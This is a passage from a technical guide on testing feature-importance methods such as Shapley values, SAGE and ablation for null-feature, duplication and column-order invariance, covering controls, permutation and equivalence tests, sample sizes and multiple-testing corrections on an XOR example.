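| Reorder the columns | X₁ 1/6, C 1/6, X₂ 2/3, N 0 | the same | Each named feature keeps its score |

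The Shapley value fails only duplication invariance. Other rules give different scores, so the test should compare the scores within each pair rather than require these exact numbers.

A new column should go at the right-hand end so that the others don't move, and the rows should stay in the same order. One of the clone comparisons in the 2023 study changed the column order too. Some settings depend on the number of columns. For n columns, many random forests consider √n features at each split, rounded down, which is 1 for three columns and 2 for four. Adding C then changes the algorithm as well as the data, so it is worth running the pair both with the default setting and with this number fixed.

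A tester should run all 24 possible orders of the four columns, because comparing only two can miss an effect of order. For example, if a rule credits each feature with what it adds in column order, X₂ gets all the credit whenever X₁ or its copy C comes before it, which happens in 16 of the 24 orders. A tester who compared (X₁, C, X₂, N) with one other order chosen at random would have a 65% chance (15 in 23) of seeing no change.

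Since X₁ and C are identical, the 24 orders produce 12 different tables of numbers. Each table appears twice, with the names X₁ and C swapped. A deterministic method that ignores column names therefore gives X₁ and C equal credit if it passes the order test on all 24 orders.

### Rescale the scores, then set a tolerance

Scores must be on a common scale before one tolerance can suit every method. Spieker and colleagues rescaled SHAP and LIME scores by the highest score before applying thresholds, and Burk's R package *xplainfi* has an option to do the same.

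Dividing each table's scores by their own maximum works within one table but can mislead when two tables are compared. X₂'s Shapley value is ½ before cloning and 2/3 afterwards, but both become 1, which hides the effect of the clone. This scaling also magnifies noise when no feature matters, since scores of 0.001 and 0.0005 become 1 and 0.5. It is better to divide all the scores by the top score on the table with X₁, X₂ and N. The Shapley values of X₁ and X₂ are then 1 and 1 before cloning, and 1/3 and 4/3 afterwards. If that top score is zero, the method has missed both informative features and the scores can't be rescaled.

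The tolerance should be the smallest difference that would change a decision. For example, an analyst who drops every feature that scores below 5% of the top one could use 0.05. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain that no universal rule exists for choosing it and that researchers should justify their choice openly. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends fixing such bounds in advance, which prevents a tester from widening the tolerance until a favoured method passes.

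### Controls, and the converse of the null-feature test

Before testing an unfamiliar method, run the same code on rules whose behaviour is known. When Saha and Kanewala tested a classifier program, they first ran all their test cases on the original version and found no violations. Only then did they insert faults. The table shows what the test code should report for six controls on the four-column example:

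| Control | N scores zero | Only N scores zero | Equal credit | Duplication invariance | Order invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| MCI (largest contribution to any set) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Ablation | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Credit in column order | pass | fail | fail in some orders | pass | fail |
| Zero for every feature | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
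| Random numbers from 0 to 1 | fail | fail | only on average | only on average | pass, in distribution |

The method that scores every feature zero fails only the second test, "only N scores zero". That test also checks that any feature with a score of zero is null. X₁, C and X₂ are not null, so their scores must exceed the tolerance.

Ablation fails the second test because of its rule, not because of a bug in the code. The feature-alone rule gives four scores of zero here, as the useless method does. A second target, Y = X₁, distinguishes the two methods, because the feature-alone rule then gives X₁ and C a score of 1 each.

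Spieker and colleagues used random scores as a control. When they shifted features that the random scores rated as unimportant, the prediction or the scores changed noticeably every time, compared with about 30% of the time for SHAP and LIME. Random scores can't serve as a failing control for column order, because their distribution is the same in every order. A method known to pass can be turned into a failing control by adding twice the tolerance to the score of whichever column comes first. A test that misses this fault is not sensitive enough.

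### Retraining the model or keeping it fixed

Testing a claim about the data involves training a new model on each table. Testing a claim about a model involves keeping the model fixed and rearranging its inputs along with the columns. If the test adds a column, the fixed model needs an extra input that it ignores. A duplicate added this way is an unused feature, so it may be wrong to require that it get the same credit as the original.

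Retraining a model adds random variation to its feature-importance scores. In *xplainfi*, the standard errors for the Shapley method SAGE cover only the uncertainty from sampling feature orders for one trained model, so they understate how much the scores would vary if the model were retrained. To measure that variation, the tester has to repeat the whole process, including training.

### The order test for a random method

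For a random method, the test has to compare distributions of scores, because the averages can match even when the distributions differ. Suppose a method splits credit equally between two copies of a feature when their columns are adjacent, and otherwise gives it all to one of them by a coin toss. Each copy has the same average score in every column order, but its score varies from run to run only when the copies are not adjacent.

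The following test compares all 24 orders at once, with R runs of each:

```
scale = top average score on the table (X1, X2, N)

for each of the 24 column orders:
    repeat R times:
        run the method on the reordered table with a new seed
        match each score to its column name
        divide the scores by scale
        store them with a label for the column order

T = average distance between two runs with the same label

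count = 0
repeat 9,999 times:
    shuffle the labels among the stored runs
    compute T again with the shuffled labels
    if the new T is no larger than the original T:
        count = count + 1

p = (count + 1) / 10,000
```

The distance between two runs is the Euclidean distance between their lists of four scores. If column order matters, runs with the same order tend to be closer together than runs with different orders, so the original T is smaller than most of the shuffled ones. A p-value below 0.05 is evidence against order invariance.

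This is a permutation test, so it doesn't assume that the scores follow a normal distribution. *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives the general formula for the p-value, including the 1 added to the numerator and denominator. According to *Testing Equality of Distributions via Repeatedly Integrated Quantile Metrics* (2026), this addition keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level even in small samples. Ties make the test more conservative.

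SciPy's *permutation_test* runs permutation tests in Python with any statistic and uses 9,999 shuffles by default. To compare just two orders, a tester can use the energy distance. This is twice the average distance between runs from different orders, minus the average distance within each order. With equally many runs of each order, it gives the same test as the statistic T. *Computationally efficient permutation tests for the multivariate two-sample problem* (Chaibub Neto, 2024) describes faster ways to compute the energy distance, and the Python package *PTED* implements a test based on it.

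Each run needs its own seed. If both orders use the same seeds, the runs are not independent, and a fault that depends on the seed can look like an effect of column order.

### A high p-value is not a pass

A high p-value can mean that column order makes no difference, or that the test had too few runs to detect a difference. Tomek and colleagues illustrate this with the heart rates of two small groups. The difference is not significant (p = 0.28), but the data are consistent with a difference of more than three beats per minute.

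To support a claim that two averages are nearly equal, use an equivalence test. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the tolerance and the other to rule out a difference below minus the tolerance. This amounts to computing a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking where it lies:

- If the whole interval is within the tolerance, the averages are equivalent for practical purposes.
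- If the whole interval is outside the tolerance, the method fails.
- If the interval crosses a boundary, the result is undecided, and the tester needs more runs.

The same check works for a single score. The interval for N should lie within the tolerance, and the intervals for X₁, C and X₂ should lie outside it. To test for equal credit, the tester can use the difference between the scores of X₁ and C in each run.

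With enough runs, the permutation test may detect a difference that the equivalence test shows is smaller than the tolerance. The method then strictly violates order invariance, but the effect is too small to matter. A tester needs both tests because the equivalence test compares only averages.

The number of runs depends on how much the scores vary. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, starts from a formula that gives, when the true difference is zero and both groups are the same size,

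runs per order = 2σ² (z_α + z_{β/2})² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs and Δ is the tolerance. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most α, and the chance of missing a true equivalence is β. The z values come from the normal distribution. With α = 0.05, β = 0.2 and σ equal to the tolerance, the formula gives 18 runs per order.

That is enough for one comparison. Comparing four features' scores in the original order with their scores in each of the other 23 orders takes 92 comparisons. Setting β to 0.2/92 gives a truly invariant method at least an 80% chance of passing all 92. The formula then gives 45 runs per order, or 1,080 in total. If σ is half the tolerance, it gives 12 per order, or 288 in total. Ten trial runs give a rough estimate of σ. The formula can give slightly too few runs when samples are small, so it is sensible to add a few.

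The R package TOSTER, by Lakens and Caldwell (2025), performs equivalence tests and calculates their power. Tomek and colleagues also offer a free online calculator for people who don't want to write code.

### Correcting for many tests

If a method has no faults, 20 independent tests at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests. Holm's method guarantees the same limit but can detect more real faults. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

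Someone screening hundreds of methods may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures. R has functions for all three corrections, and *xplainfi* can apply them to the p-values from its own tests of whether each feature's importance is zero.

The 92 equivalence tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the method passes only if it passes all of them. If even one true difference exceeds the tolerance, the chance of an overall pass is at most 5%. Deterministic methods need no correction either, since a difference larger than rounding error can't be due to chance.

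### Repeating the test on less tidy data

Two-valued columns can't reveal some faults, such as the tendency of tree impurity importance to credit noise columns that have many possible values. A tester can check for this fault by replacing N with random decimal numbers. Exact balance is then impossible, so drawing new data for each run keeps one unlucky sample from affecting every result.

The *xplainfi* package can also simulate regression data with noise features and near-copies. In one of its datasets, X₂ has a correlation of about 0.99 with X₁, and neither affects the target directly. For several other datasets, the manual gives the expected pattern of scores but not exact values, and it warns that the pattern can depend on the kind of model.

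### Finding the cause of a failure

A failure can come from the rule, the value function, the model or the estimate. To find out which, start with an exact calculation and replace one part at a time with the part the package uses:

1. **The rule.** Apply the rule to the 16 exact values of v. If the failure is already there, the rule causes it, and more data or a better model won't help. The Shapley value fails duplication invariance at this step.
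2. **The value function.** Compute v from the handwritten XOR model, using the package's way of removing features. Then check that {X₁, X₂} and {C, X₂} have the same value, that adding N changes nothing, and that column order has no effect. The first check fails for an interventional v and succeeds for a conditional one.
3. **The model.** Replace the handwritten model with a trained one, and check whether it predicts Y correctly. In the 2023 study, the importance scores from AdaBoost, which combines many small trees, added up to 0 instead of 1 on three XOR datasets. Its trees usually make only one split each, and no sum of such trees can represent XOR, so the model probably never learned the target.
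4. **The estimate.** Replace the exact calculation with the package's sampling. By default, *xplainfi* samples ten feature orders for SAGE. With ten orders and exact values of v, the score of X₁ would have a standard error of 0.12, almost as large as the score itself (0.167). Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 1,400 orders. If the failure shrinks as the number of samples grows, sampling is the cause.

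The second step can be difficult for conditional scores when the table contains a clone. The Gaussian sampler in *xplainfi* uses a formula that inverts a covariance matrix, which is impossible when two columns are identical. The package also has samplers based on trees and nearest neighbours, which don't use this formula.

Methods without a value function need a different check. For tree impurity importance, we can keep the trained tree and reorder only its input columns. If the scores now stay the same, the dependence on order comes from training.

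The balanced table is a demanding test of tie-breaking because no first split improves purity, so all four columns tie. Suppose the program splits anyway and always chooses the leftmost column. If a copy of X₁ comes before X₂, the tree splits on that copy before X₂, and X₂ gets all the credit. If X₂ comes before both copies, the leftmost copy gets all the credit. The scores therefore match those of the column-order rule, up to scale. Repeating the order test with random tie-breaking and a new seed for each run can confirm that ties are the cause.
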